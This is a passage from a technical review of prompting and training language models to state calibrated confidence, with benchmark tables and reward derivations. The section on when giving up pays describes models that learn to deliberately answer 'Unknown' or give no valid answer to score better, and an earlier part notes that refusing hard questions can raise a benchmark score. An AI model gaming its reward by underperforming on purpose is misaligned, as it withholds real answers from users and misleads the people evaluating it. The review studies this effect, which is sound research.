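
The commenter on mishajw's report used this format, which is the only one of the three that allows a multi-option Brier score. It also works for open-ended questions if the model lists several possible answers and adds "none of the above" to cover the rest.

A prompt can ask for confidence after the model has reasoned about the question or before it starts.

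> Work through the question and choose an answer. Then give the probability that it is correct.

> Before you start, give the probability that you will get this question right.

Confidence stated before the model answers is a forecast of whether an attempt will succeed, while confidence stated afterwards is a judgement of one particular answer. By then the text contains an argument for that answer, which could make the answer look more certain than it is.

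Few-shot prompts put worked examples before the real question.

> Mars has (A) one moon, (B) two, (C) three, (D) four. Probabilities: A 3, B 92, C 3, D 2.

A few examples can teach a model the format but not calibration, which can only be measured across many answers. If every example is confident and correct, the model may copy the confidence. Still, worked examples improved the calibration of P(True) in Kadavath and colleagues' tests.

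Researchers can also run any of these prompts several times and combine the replies. When each reply gives a single confidence number, they add up the confidence each answer received and divide by the total for all answers. If three replies are C at 80%, C at 60% and B at 60%, C gets 140 out of 200, or 70%. This accounts for both how often the model gives an answer and how confident it is each time.

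Finally, a prompt can announce how the probabilities will be scored.

> I will score your probabilities by their squared error, so report exactly what you believe.

### Bad sums, favourite numbers and refusals

A top-k prompt doesn't require the probabilities to add up to 100%, and they often don't. In the example from Wang and colleagues, the model gave its top guess 95% and its second guess 35%, although only one could be right. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites a similar finding by Wang and Stengel-Eskin, who also found that models remained overconfident when they listed several candidates.

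Asking for a total of 100% doesn't guarantee one either. The model that ended at 60% first wrote numbers that added up to 115%, then corrected them by cutting the least likely options to 2% each. If the final numbers still don't add up to 100%, researchers can divide each one by the total. This barely changes the numbers when three options get 33% each, but when the sum is 130%, it turns 95% into 73%. The corrected score therefore partly reflects the researchers' arithmetic, so they should report how often the sums differed from 100% and by how much.

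Xiong and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Jhang, found that models' stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100% and was usually a multiple of five. Rounding a calibrated probability to the nearest 5% changes it by at most 2.5 points, which adds at most about 0.0006 to the expected binary Brier score. Clustering near the top of the scale can add much more, about 0.06 if a model gives 95% to answers that are right 70% of the time.

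Jhang's own experiments show that recent models still tend to give probabilities near the ends of the scale. Jhang asked 15 model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for the probabilities of everyday inferences. Asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them, instead of asking for one, reduced the share of extreme answers by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. But in most configurations, the averaged estimates moved less in the right direction when the model received new evidence. The questions had no known probabilities, so Jhang could not test whether the less extreme answers were better calibrated.

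Some replies contain no usable number. Leaving them out would make a model that refuses hard questions look better than it is, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues replace each one with a random answer at 25% confidence. The replacement has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, so a badly calibrated model can still improve its average by refusing. GPT-5 Nano failed to give a usable answer 18.7% of the time, the highest rate among the 15 models tested. Most refusals across the benchmark were on questions about the exact words of well-known texts, and most of those were because of copyright.

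### The first comparisons

The idea that chat models can state better-calibrated probabilities than they assign to their answers goes back to *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). The paper tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on trivia, science questions and TruthfulQA. The models wrote short answers, and another model judged whether they matched the reference answers. Because the interface didn't provide token probabilities, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and used the most common answer's share as a baseline.

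These are the results for GPT-3.5-turbo on SciQ, the set of science questions. The third column shows the calibration error after fitting a single temperature to correct the scale, and the last shows the model's accuracy on the half of the questions where it was most confident.

| Source of confidence | ECE | ECE after temperature | Accuracy on most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sampled answers | 0.259 | 0.196 | 78.0% |
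| One guess with a number | 0.243 | 0.095 | 77.9% |
| Two guesses | 0.140 | 0.064 | 77.0% |
| Four guesses | 0.070 | 0.056 | 76.2% |

Asking for four guesses instead of one greatly reduced the calibration error, but accuracy barely changed on the half of the questions where the model was most confident. Rescaling the single-guess probabilities with one fitted temperature gave most of the same improvement. So the extra guesses seem to have mainly corrected the scale of the model's probabilities, without making it better at picking out the questions it could answer.

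The sampling baseline was also weak, because ten samples give a noisy estimate and the share of the most common answer tends to overstate that answer's probability. The table is therefore better evidence about the prompts than about whether stated probabilities beat the model's underlying ones.

Small changes in the procedure had large effects. ECE on SciQ rose from 0.070 to 0.136 when the model gave its four guesses first and their probabilities in a later reply. Reasoning before giving a single number raised it from 0.243 to 0.325. Tian and colleagues also let the model choose from phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely". Converting the phrases to numbers using a survey of 123 people gave an ECE of 0.163, while using the model's own accuracy for each phrase gave 0.066. The model's choice of phrase was informative about its accuracy, but the phrases corresponded to somewhat different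 probabilities from those people assign to them.

GPT-4's error on TruthfulQA fell from 0.345 with one guess to 0.198 with four, which is still high. A model that has learned a misconception may leave the truth out of its guesses or give it very little probability.

Xiong and colleagues also found that top-k prompts reduced calibration error and that more capable models tended to be less overconfident, but no technique they tested consistently beat the others. Tian and colleagues also got mixed results. Asking GPT-4 for four guesses helped on SciQ and TruthfulQA but increased its calibration error on trivia. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that prompting alone isn't enough for good calibration and that models need fine-tuning.

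### Dividing 100% among the options

Wang and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of these formats. Three of their tests were multiple-choice: MedQA (medical exam questions), MMLU-Pro (many academic and professional subjects), and MedXpertQA (much harder medical questions). Every prompt told the model to reason first. The Brier scores are binary and use only the model's top answer.

| Test and model | Accuracy | Brier, one number | Brier, two guesses | Brier, distribution | ECE, one number → distribution | AUROC, one number → distribution |
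|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, GPT-4.1 | 94% | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.053 → 0.073 | 0.679 → 0.812 |
| MedQA, Qwen3-4B | 76% | 0.238 | 0.207 | 0.173 | 0.224 → 0.044 | 0.663 → 0.672 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0.172 | 0.141 | 0.124 | 0.172 → 0.045 | 0.715 → 0.812 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 71% | 0.250 | 0.236 | 0.174 | 0.243 → 0.091 | 0.764 → 0.773 |
| MedXpertQA, GPT-4.1 | 40% | 0.559 | 0.399 | 0.309 | 0.564 → 0.290 | 0.551 → 0.656 |
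| MedXpertQA, Qwen3-4B | 17% | 0.789 | 0.733 | 0.395 | 0.808 → 0.472 | 0.548 → 0.564 |

The distribution prompt had the best Brier score in five of the six rows, and accuracy hardly depended on the prompt. For Qwen3-4B, almost all of the improvement was in calibration, and AUROC rose by less than 0.02 on each test. GPT-4.1 also became much better at ranking its answers. Part of that gain may come from breaking ties. If a model writes 95% after most answers, those answers can't be ranked against each other, and Wang and colleagues' AUROC formula gives no credit for ties. Spreading the numbers out can reveal distinctions the model could already make.

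Asking for a distribution made models less confident, which helps only if they were already too confident. On MedQA, four of the six models tested had a worse ECE with a distribution than with a single number, and all four were right more than 80% of the time. GPT-4.1 must have become underconfident on at least some questions, because it got only 6% of them wrong and overconfidence could therefore contribute at most 0.06 to its ECE of 0.073. The Brier score also worsened for DeepSeek-V3, from 0.089 to 0.097, and for Baichuan-M2, a medical model, from 0.130 to 0.161.

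On MedXpertQA, by contrast, the correction was far too small. GPT-4.1 would have scored 0.24 if it had given every answer a probability of 40%, its overall accuracy, but it scored 0.309, which is worse. Qwen3-4B would have scored 0.14 if it had always stated its own overall accuracy, but it scored 0.395.

The improvement seems to come more from having to make the probabilities add up than from considering additional options. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B scored 0.236 with two guesses, 0.240 with four, and 0.231 when it gave a probability for every option without a required total. With a required total, it scored 0.174. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards helped less, giving 0.192. The gap was larger for GPT-4.1, which scored 0.167 with rescaling and 0.124 with a required total. On MedXpertQA, rescaling worked better for both models because it lowered their confidence further.

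Wang and colleagues tried long instructions that told the model to consider alternatives and list its uncertainties before giving one number. On HotpotQA, a set of open-ended questions that require combining several facts, these instructions improved Qwen3-4B's Brier score from 0.632 to 0.433 but didn't improve GPT-4.1's. Both models still did better with the short distribution prompt.

Reasoning models showed the same general pattern. GPT-5-mini scored 0.145 on MMLU-Pro when asked for a single number and 0.120 when asked for a distribution. The distribution did slightly worse on MedQA, where the model was already right about 94% of the time. More reasoning did not solve the problem on its own. With a single number on MMLU-Pro, the version of Qwen3-4B trained for long reasoning had a slightly better Brier score than the ordinary version but a lower AUROC (0.685 compared with 0.764).

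Repeated sampling improved all the formats overall. Wang and colleagues drew up to 16 replies per question on MMLU-Pro and combined the stated confidences. Weighting each vote by a single stated confidence did worse than just counting votes. The distribution format needed about a sixth of the computation to match the best Brier score of the strongest alternative.

Asking for a distribution failed most clearly on mathematics. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-4B's Brier score worsened from 0.240 with a single number to 0.298 with a distribution. Its accuracy also fell, from 73% to 67%, and its AUROC from 0.741 to 0.653. Wang and colleagues suggest that a chain of calculations usually leads to one answer, so the model has no natural list of alternatives. It may be able to flag a possible mistake without being able to work out what the correct answer would be.

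### Does the format still matter after training?

Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models with each prompt. The reward was one point for a right answer, minus the binary Brier score. When the prompt asked for a distribution, any reply whose probabilities didn't add up to one received −1, the same as a wrong answer given with complete confidence.

Training Qwen3-4B on medical questions improved its Brier score on MedQA from 0.238 to 0.160 when it gave a single number and from 0.173 to 0.141 when it gave a distribution. The distribution's AUROC also rose from 0.672 to 0.763, so training improved how well the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, as well as their scale. On OlympiadBench, training on mathematics lowered the distribution's Brier score from 0.298 to 0.201, better than the 0.225 of a model trained to give a single number.

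The format mattered most on questions unlike those in training. After medical training, the single-number model scored 0.214 on MMLU-Pro, still worse than the untrained model's 0.174 with a distribution prompt, and its AUROC fell from 0.764 to 0.668. The distribution model improved on both measures, to 0.159 and 0.800. However, Llama-3.2-3B did slightly better on MedQA when trained to give a single number.

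The reward used only the probability of the top answer, but the rest of the distribution improved too. Qwen3-4B's multi-option Brier score fell from 0.387 to 0.347 on MedQA and from 0.452 to 0.435 on MMLU-Pro. On MedXpertQA it fell from 1.190 to 1.124, which is still worse than giving every option the same probability, since that always scores below 1.

### Announcing the scoring rule

The Brier score encourages people who want a good score to report their probabilities honestly. A prompt can describe this scoring rule, but the description doesn't reward the model for scoring well. It could still help by making clear that the model should report a probability, not just express support for its answer.

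In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared a prompt that only asked for probabilities with one that also stated that squared error would determine the score. They used four yes-or-no medical tasks about heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in infants. Each task had 200 cases, and the models answered each case five times.

| Model | Spread between repeats of the plain prompt | Difference between the two prompts |
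|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11.0 points | 10.8 points |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 8.9 points | 7.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.1 points | 9.5 points |
| Llama-4 Scout | 9.7 points | 21.8 points |

The spread is a standard deviation, so two independent replies to the same prompt would typically differ by about 1.4 times the spread. The announcement therefore had no visible effect on GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1. Llama-4 Scout's answers did change, most on diabetes, where they moved by 25 points, while repeats of the plain prompt varied by only 4.

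The comparison measured how far the answers moved, not whether they became more accurate, so Llama's new probabilities could have been better or worse. For the other models, the result gives little reason to expect that announcing a scoring rule would improve calibration. Announcing absolute error as the rule would be a more revealing test, and Yamin and colleagues include a prompt for it in their appendix. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely gets the best expected score by reporting 100%. A model that responded to the incentive would move its answers to 0% or 100%, while one that took the announcement only as a request for care would not.

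### Scores on ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, tests how well recent models do when asked to state their confidence as a single number. It has 200 private four-option questions, split equally among spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact words from well-known texts, and facts the model cannot know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times.

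The last column below shows the Brier score each model would have had if it had given every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. These scores are not from the benchmark.

| Model or person | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
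| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have the same Brier score, but more of Gemini's score comes from accuracy. Claude's confidence was more informative about which answers were right, and the human volunteer's was the most informative. Only one person took the test, with a minute per question and internet access, so the human result is weak evidence about people in general.

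Five models scored worse than the random guesser's 0.1875, which is hard to beat for a model that is right more than half the time. Claude Opus 4.1 was one of them, but its stated confidence was still more useful than a constant. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than both the guesser and a constant. Nearly all its answers had a confidence near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and the high-confidence answers were wrong far too often.

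The cluster at 25% may come partly from the prompt, which tells models that 25 means a random guess. On the unknowable questions, strong models often gave 25% but guessed right far more often than that. They seem to have used 25% to mean "I don't know" rather than to estimate how often they would be right.

The mix of questions also makes discrimination easier than it would be within one subject, because a model can gain a lot just by recognising that it is more likely to be right about a calculation than about a kiosk. Reasoning effort had no clear effect beyond the lowest setting. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low effort, 0.117 with standard and 0.121 with high, and scores varied by about 0.01 between runs. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models since, so these results don't show how well the best current models do.

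### What prompting fixes and what it leaves

A better prompt most reliably reduces overconfidence on questions that a model often gets wrong. It can also make the model underconfident on easier questions, so anyone using a distribution prompt should check it on labelled questions from the intended subject. With a few hundred such questions, they could also rescale the stated probabilities directly, as Tian and colleagues did with a single temperature.

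A better Brier score under a calibration prompt is therefore weak evidence of the clearer internal representation of truth that the commenter conjectured. Qwen3-4B's Brier score on MMLU-Pro improved by almost a third, while its AUROC barely changed. If a probe improved under the same prompt, it would be measuring something the Brier score cannot capture.

Stated probabilities also leave out information that affects a model's choices. Yamin and colleagues had models state the probability that each patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, decide whether the patient had it. If the stated probability contained everything relevant to the decision, the decision would add no information about the patient. It added information in all 16 combinations of model and task.

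The effect was largest for Llama-4 Scout, where using the model's decision along with its stated probability reduced the squared error of predictions about the patients by 15% on average. The reduction was about 5% or 6% for the other models, with wide margins of error. Correcting the scale of the stated probabilities didn't remove the effect, so miscalibration alone can't explain it.

Noise in the stated probabilities may explain some of the missing information. They varied by about ten points between repeats, so a decision made in a separate conversation is partly a second measurement of the same judgement. Averaging many stated probabilities for each patient before adding the decision would help show how much is due to noise. If the decision still improved the predictions, the model would be using information about the patient that it doesn't put into its stated probabilities, however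 often it is asked.

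## How are models trained to state calibrated probabilities?

Calibration training uses feedback on which answers were right to change a model's weights, which prompting leaves unchanged. Developers can give the model a target confidence to copy, score the probability it assigns to every confidence value it could state, or reward a whole response for both its answer and its confidence. Most researchers train only the model's confidence in its chosen answer, so the feedback depends on whether that answer is correct, not on whether each option is true. Wang and colleagues instead trained models to divide 100% among the options.

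### Copying a target confidence

Supervised fine-tuning requires examples of the right output, but no one knows the right confidence for a single question, because the model's answer is either right or wrong. Researchers therefore group similar questions and use the model's accuracy on the group as the target confidence.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to state calibrated probabilities for its answers to arithmetic questions. They divided the questions into narrow types, such as adding numbers of a certain length, and measured GPT-3's accuracy on each type. If GPT-3 got 61% of a type right, they trained it to write 61% after every answer of that type. They used about 10,000 examples, all involving addition or subtraction. The probability targets are crude, because an easy question like 10 × 10 would get a low target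 if GPT-3 failed most other multiplications of two-digit numbers.

The fine-tuned model was then tested on questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 100. GPT-3 answered these much more accurately than the training questions, with a median accuracy of 65% compared with 21%. The model's Brier score was 0.220, compared with 0.341 for always giving the one confidence level that scored best on the training questions. The model was still underconfident, as one would expect after training on harder questions. On multiplication and division, it did no better than the constant confidence level (0.155 compared with 0.153), and GPT-3's original token probabilities did better than both, at 0.104.

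Lin and colleagues also found signs that GPT-3 had much of the necessary information before fine-tuning. Putting 50 examples in the prompt gave almost the same calibration as fine-tuning. A linear probe on GPT-3's embeddings (vectors that summarise a text) was trained on addition and subtraction, and it also predicted whether answers were correct on multiplication and division. Lin and colleagues called this evidence tentative, and the embeddings came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to compare the meanings of texts.

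Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, gave each question its own target. They worked with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, and built the targets in four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to a question and find the most common one.
2. Calculate its share of the ten, which measures output consistency.
3. Look at all the questions with the same consistency and find how often the most common answer was right. On MMLU-Pro, eight matching answers out of ten might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%.
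4. Train the model to write the most common answer with that accuracy as its confidence, after adding random noise of up to five percentage points.

Steyvers and colleagues trained models on questions from MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then tested GPT-4.1-mini on new questions from the same sets. Its ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.04 on MMLU-Pro, while its AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.67. On GSM8K, ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.06 and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.77. On TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.08 and AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.86. Accuracy hardly changed. ECE before training was higher than it would be on the original datasets, because the researchers had removed many questions on which all ten answers agreed, which tend to be easy.

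They also tried skipping the third step and training the model to state its raw consistency. Calibration was much worse, with an ECE of 0.31 on MMLU-Pro, but AUROC was 0.69, slightly higher than with the full method. The information about which answers were right had therefore corrected the scale of the stated probabilities, while the model had become better at discrimination by learning to predict its own consistency. A model can apparently learn to rank its answers better without being told which ones are true.

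### Scoring every possible number

Sampling ten answers per question takes a lot of compute, and the targets depend on how researchers group the questions. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by applying the Brier score to the probabilities the model assigns to the confidence tokens.

The model first writes an answer and the word "Confidence". At that point it has a probability for every token that could come next, including the numbers from 0 to 100. The method renormalises the probabilities of those 101 numbers so that they add up to one. If qᵢ is the probability of writing the number i, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

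Σᵢ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

This loss is the average binary Brier score the model would get if it wrote its confidence many times. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of writing a confidence of 90 and a 20% chance of writing 50. If its answer is wrong, the loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.698. If the answer is right, the loss is 0.058.

If the answer has a probability c of being right, the expected loss is

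Σᵢ qᵢ (i/100 − c)² + c(1 − c)

Only the first term depends on what the model writes. That term is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to c, so a model with a two-thirds chance of being right should always write 67. A model that writes 47 half of the time and 87 the other half also averages 67, but it gets a worse expected score.

Li and colleagues needed only 2,000 HotpotQA questions, with one answer to each, and training took four minutes on four GPUs. They used LoRA in every layer, so training could change both the information in the hidden states and how the model turns that information into a number. That may be why the method did slightly better than a classifier fitted to the original model's final hidden states.

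The benefits varied between models. On new HotpotQA questions, Llama-3.1-8B's ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041 and its AUROC rose from 0.688 to 0.738. Ministral-8B's AUROC rose more, from 0.520 to 0.791, and its ECE fell from 0.677 to 0.103. Qwen2.5-7B's ECE fell only from 0.631 to 0.421, so the model remained far too confident.

This loss doesn't reward a model for choosing an obviously wrong answer, because it applies only to the confidence that follows. But it doesn't reward accuracy either, and the same weights produce both the answer and the confidence. Llama's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 33.2% on HotpotQA and from 71.1% to 66.8% on StrategyQA, a set of questions with unstated reasoning steps. Llama also needed an ordinary next-token loss, without which it sometimes left out its confidence or repeated itself.

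Two further tests suggest where the confidence comes from. When the trained Llama model stated its confidence before answering rather than after, its average AUROC across five datasets fell from 0.674 to 0.643. Having the answer in the text helped, but the question alone provided much of the information. The model also gave better confidence estimates for GPT-4o's answers than GPT-4o did, with an average ECE of 0.097 compared with 0.164 and an AUROC of 0.628 compared with 0.595. It had no access to GPT-4o's hidden states, so it could only use the text of the question and answer, and perhaps mainly how hard the question looked.

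### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. This reward does not depend on confidence, so the model loses nothing by guessing and sounding certain. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) subtract the binary Brier score from this reward, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Wang and colleagues used the same reward in their comparison of prompt formats.

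Let p be the probability the model states. The reward for a right answer is

1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

and the reward for a wrong answer is −p². If the answer has a probability c of being right, the expected reward is

c(2p − p²) − (1 − c)p² = 2cp − p² = c² − (p − c)²

The last expression is largest when p equals c, so the model does best by stating its actual chance of being right. Its expected reward is then c², which grows with c, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

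In the earlier question, options A to D have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Choosing A with a stated confidence of 60% scores 0.36 on average, while stating 97% lowers that to 0.22. Choosing D and stating 10%, its true probability, averages only 0.01, although D would have been the better choice under the Brier penalty alone.

Damani and colleagues trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with one and a third with neither, so the model had to detect when information was missing. For each question, it generated 32 responses, each containing its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence level. Training made the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

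The table shows results on new questions with both necessary paragraphs present. The classifier is a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Correctness reward, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
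| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The model trained only for correctness was wrong 37% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.37, the same score it would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer. RLCR removed nearly all of this overconfidence and lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the improvement in Brier score came from lowering the model's overall confidence to match its accuracy. A model with RLCR's accuracy that stated 62% every time would score about 0.24, and distinguishing right answers from wrong ones lowered RLCR's score by only about another 0.03.

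RLCR's benefit came mostly from the reward and partly from the analysis the model writes before stating its confidence. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose only to 0.09. Asking the correctness-trained model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Other models improved less on HotpotQA. RLCR produced ECEs of 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.23 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.38 and 0.36 for versions trained only for correctness. Both RLCR models had an AUROC of 0.58.

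### When giving up pays better than trying

The balance between correctness and calibration has to be right. If the Brier penalty has a weight of k, an honest model with a probability c of being right expects

c − kc(1 − c)

This is c² when k = 1, as before, but it is negative when k = 2 and c is below 50%. A model could then do better on hard questions by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which scores zero. For any k above 1, there is a range of low probabilities where this strategy scores higher.

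Adding the logarithmic score to the correctness reward has the same problem. A model that states its true chance of being right gets a negative reward on average unless that chance is at least about 65%. Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a toy task where the model had to predict a random draw from five options and could decline by giving an invalid answer. The model trained with the logarithmic score declined nearly every time and had zero accuracy, while the one trained with the Brier score made real predictions and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the logarithmic score reached 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign of giving up on purpose.

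Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found the same behaviour on realistic questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed. The table shows the model's accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
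| Correctness minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus the logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the penalty reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the formula would suggest. Models trained on such rewards sometimes answered just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0.

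Models did not always give up when the scoring rule gave them an incentive to. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both the doubled penalty and the logarithmic score reduced accuracy to almost zero. On BigMath, another mathematics set, the doubled penalty did almost no damage, even on hard problems that the model usually got wrong. Tan and colleagues do not establish what determines whether a model learns to give up. They could also make the logarithmic score safe in practice by reducing its weight to about 0.19, which leaves an incentive to give up only when the chance of success is below about 1.3%.

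Rewards that never favor giving up can still differ in how much they punish overconfidence and underconfidence. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. Under RLCR's reward, stating 90% or 50% instead of 70% lowers its average reward by 0.04. Tan and colleagues also tested a reward that, for a stated probability p, gives p for a right answer and p + ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. Under this reward, stating 90% lowers the average by 0.13, while stating 50% lowers it by only 0.05. Across their experiments, harsher penalties for overconfidence generally produced less confident models. The one exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format.

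Training with that harsher reward produced good calibration on BigMath, but on DeepMath it lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on easy problems to 33.1%, compared with 53.1% for the correctness reward and 51.1% for RLCR's. A reward that satisfies the theory can therefore still make a model harder to train.

### Learning from sampled numbers

Reinforcement learning can only compare responses the model writes, which is a problem if those responses all state similar confidences. Before training, the confidences of GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B clustered around 85%, 90% and 95%. Qwen2.5-7B, when trained only for correctness, almost always stated a confidence above 90%. If all 32 responses to a question give the same wrong answer at 95%, each receives a reward of −0.90. No response has a higher reward than the average, so the model learns nothing from the question, even though a confidence of 20% would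 have received −0.04.

An experiment by Damani and colleagues may show the effect. They started with the correctness-trained model and applied a Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence, leaving the answers alone. Its ECE fell to 0.08, but its AUROC was only 0.53, and its Brier score of 0.24 was no better than if it had stated the same confidence every time. The model had learned roughly how often it was right overall, but its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues suspected that the correctness-trained model's outputs varied too little for it to learn from them. RLCR, which starts from the pretrained model, reached an AUROC of 0.69, but it also trains the answers, so the starting point may not explain the whole difference.

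Reinforcement learning can work better after supervised fine-tuning. Before using reinforcement learning to train a model on mathematics, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned it on 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 had analysed possible mistakes. This raised the AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78. But average accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, partly because the model often found the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in its place. Adding a short instruction to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

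Steyvers and colleagues added random noise to their training targets, which led GPT-4.1-mini to use 81 different confidence values on TriviaQA instead of 12 but didn't noticeably improve calibration or discrimination. The noise might still help prepare a model for reinforcement learning, but they didn't test this.

Even when a model varies its confidence, the feedback is noisy. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model sometimes states 60% and sometimes 95%. Stating 60% is better on average, scoring 0.24 compared with 0.05. But a single response at 95% scores almost 1 if the answer is right, while one at 60% scores −0.36 if it is wrong. It therefore takes many responses before 60% reliably shows a higher average score.

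ConfTuner's loss reduces this noise because it is differentiable. Training can calculate directly how a small change in the probability of each number would affect the loss, without the model having to write that number. For a fixed answer, the updates from sampling point in the same direction on average, but with random errors. Both methods still have noise from whether the answer happens to be right. The differentiable loss also doesn't fully solve the problem of a narrow starting range. The update to each number's score is proportional to its current probability, so a number the model almost never writes becomes more likely only slowly.

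Another differentiable option is a classifier that outputs a probability directly instead of writing it. In Damani and colleagues' tests, a separate classifier had a higher AUROC than RLCR on mathematics (0.78 compared with 0.67) but a lower one on new subjects (0.55 compared with 0.60). It also requires running a second large model, and it leaves the answering model unchanged, so it couldn't make truth easier to detect inside that model. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps written confidences and the Brier penalty, but trains with the confidence stated for the reasoning as well as for the answer.

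### Transfer to new subjects and tasks

The table compares results on datasets not used in training, because a model that had only memorised how hard its training questions were would be of little use on other questions. The starting point in each row is the model before calibration training, and the two averages are for RLCR.

| Model and training data | New test | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
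| GPT-4.1-mini, three datasets | TruthfulQA | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, three datasets | MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, three datasets | LegalBench (law) | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | GSM8K | 0.19 → 0.13 | 0.50 → 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | TriviaQA | 0.19 → 0.04 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | TruthfulQA | 0.38 → 0.20 | 0.54 → 0.57 |
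| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Average of six datasets | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Average of five datasets | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.60 |

Discrimination improved in every row, so the models learned more than just to be less confident overall. Calibration transferred less reliably. RLCR's average ECEs of 0.21 and 0.25 are still high, and GPT-4.1-mini became worse calibrated on TruthfulQA. GPT-4.1-mini may have carried over low confidence from its harder training questions, as GPT-3 did in the arithmetic experiment.

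ECE can also make a bad model look well calibrated on a new subject. The Qwen model trained only for correctness looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because it stated between 85% and 100% confidence for every answer, and the models were right about 90% of the time. RLCR's remaining overconfidence was clearer when Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question. The confidences of the competing answers added up to about 100% on HotpotQA, but often to more than 100% on new subjects.

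Calibration also depends on the training questions. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on GSM8K instead of HotpotQA, its ECE on GSM8K fell to 0.075, but its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.231, compared with 0.041 after HotpotQA training. Its average ECE across all five datasets was 0.148 after GSM8K training, 0.108 after HotpotQA training and 0.277 with no training.

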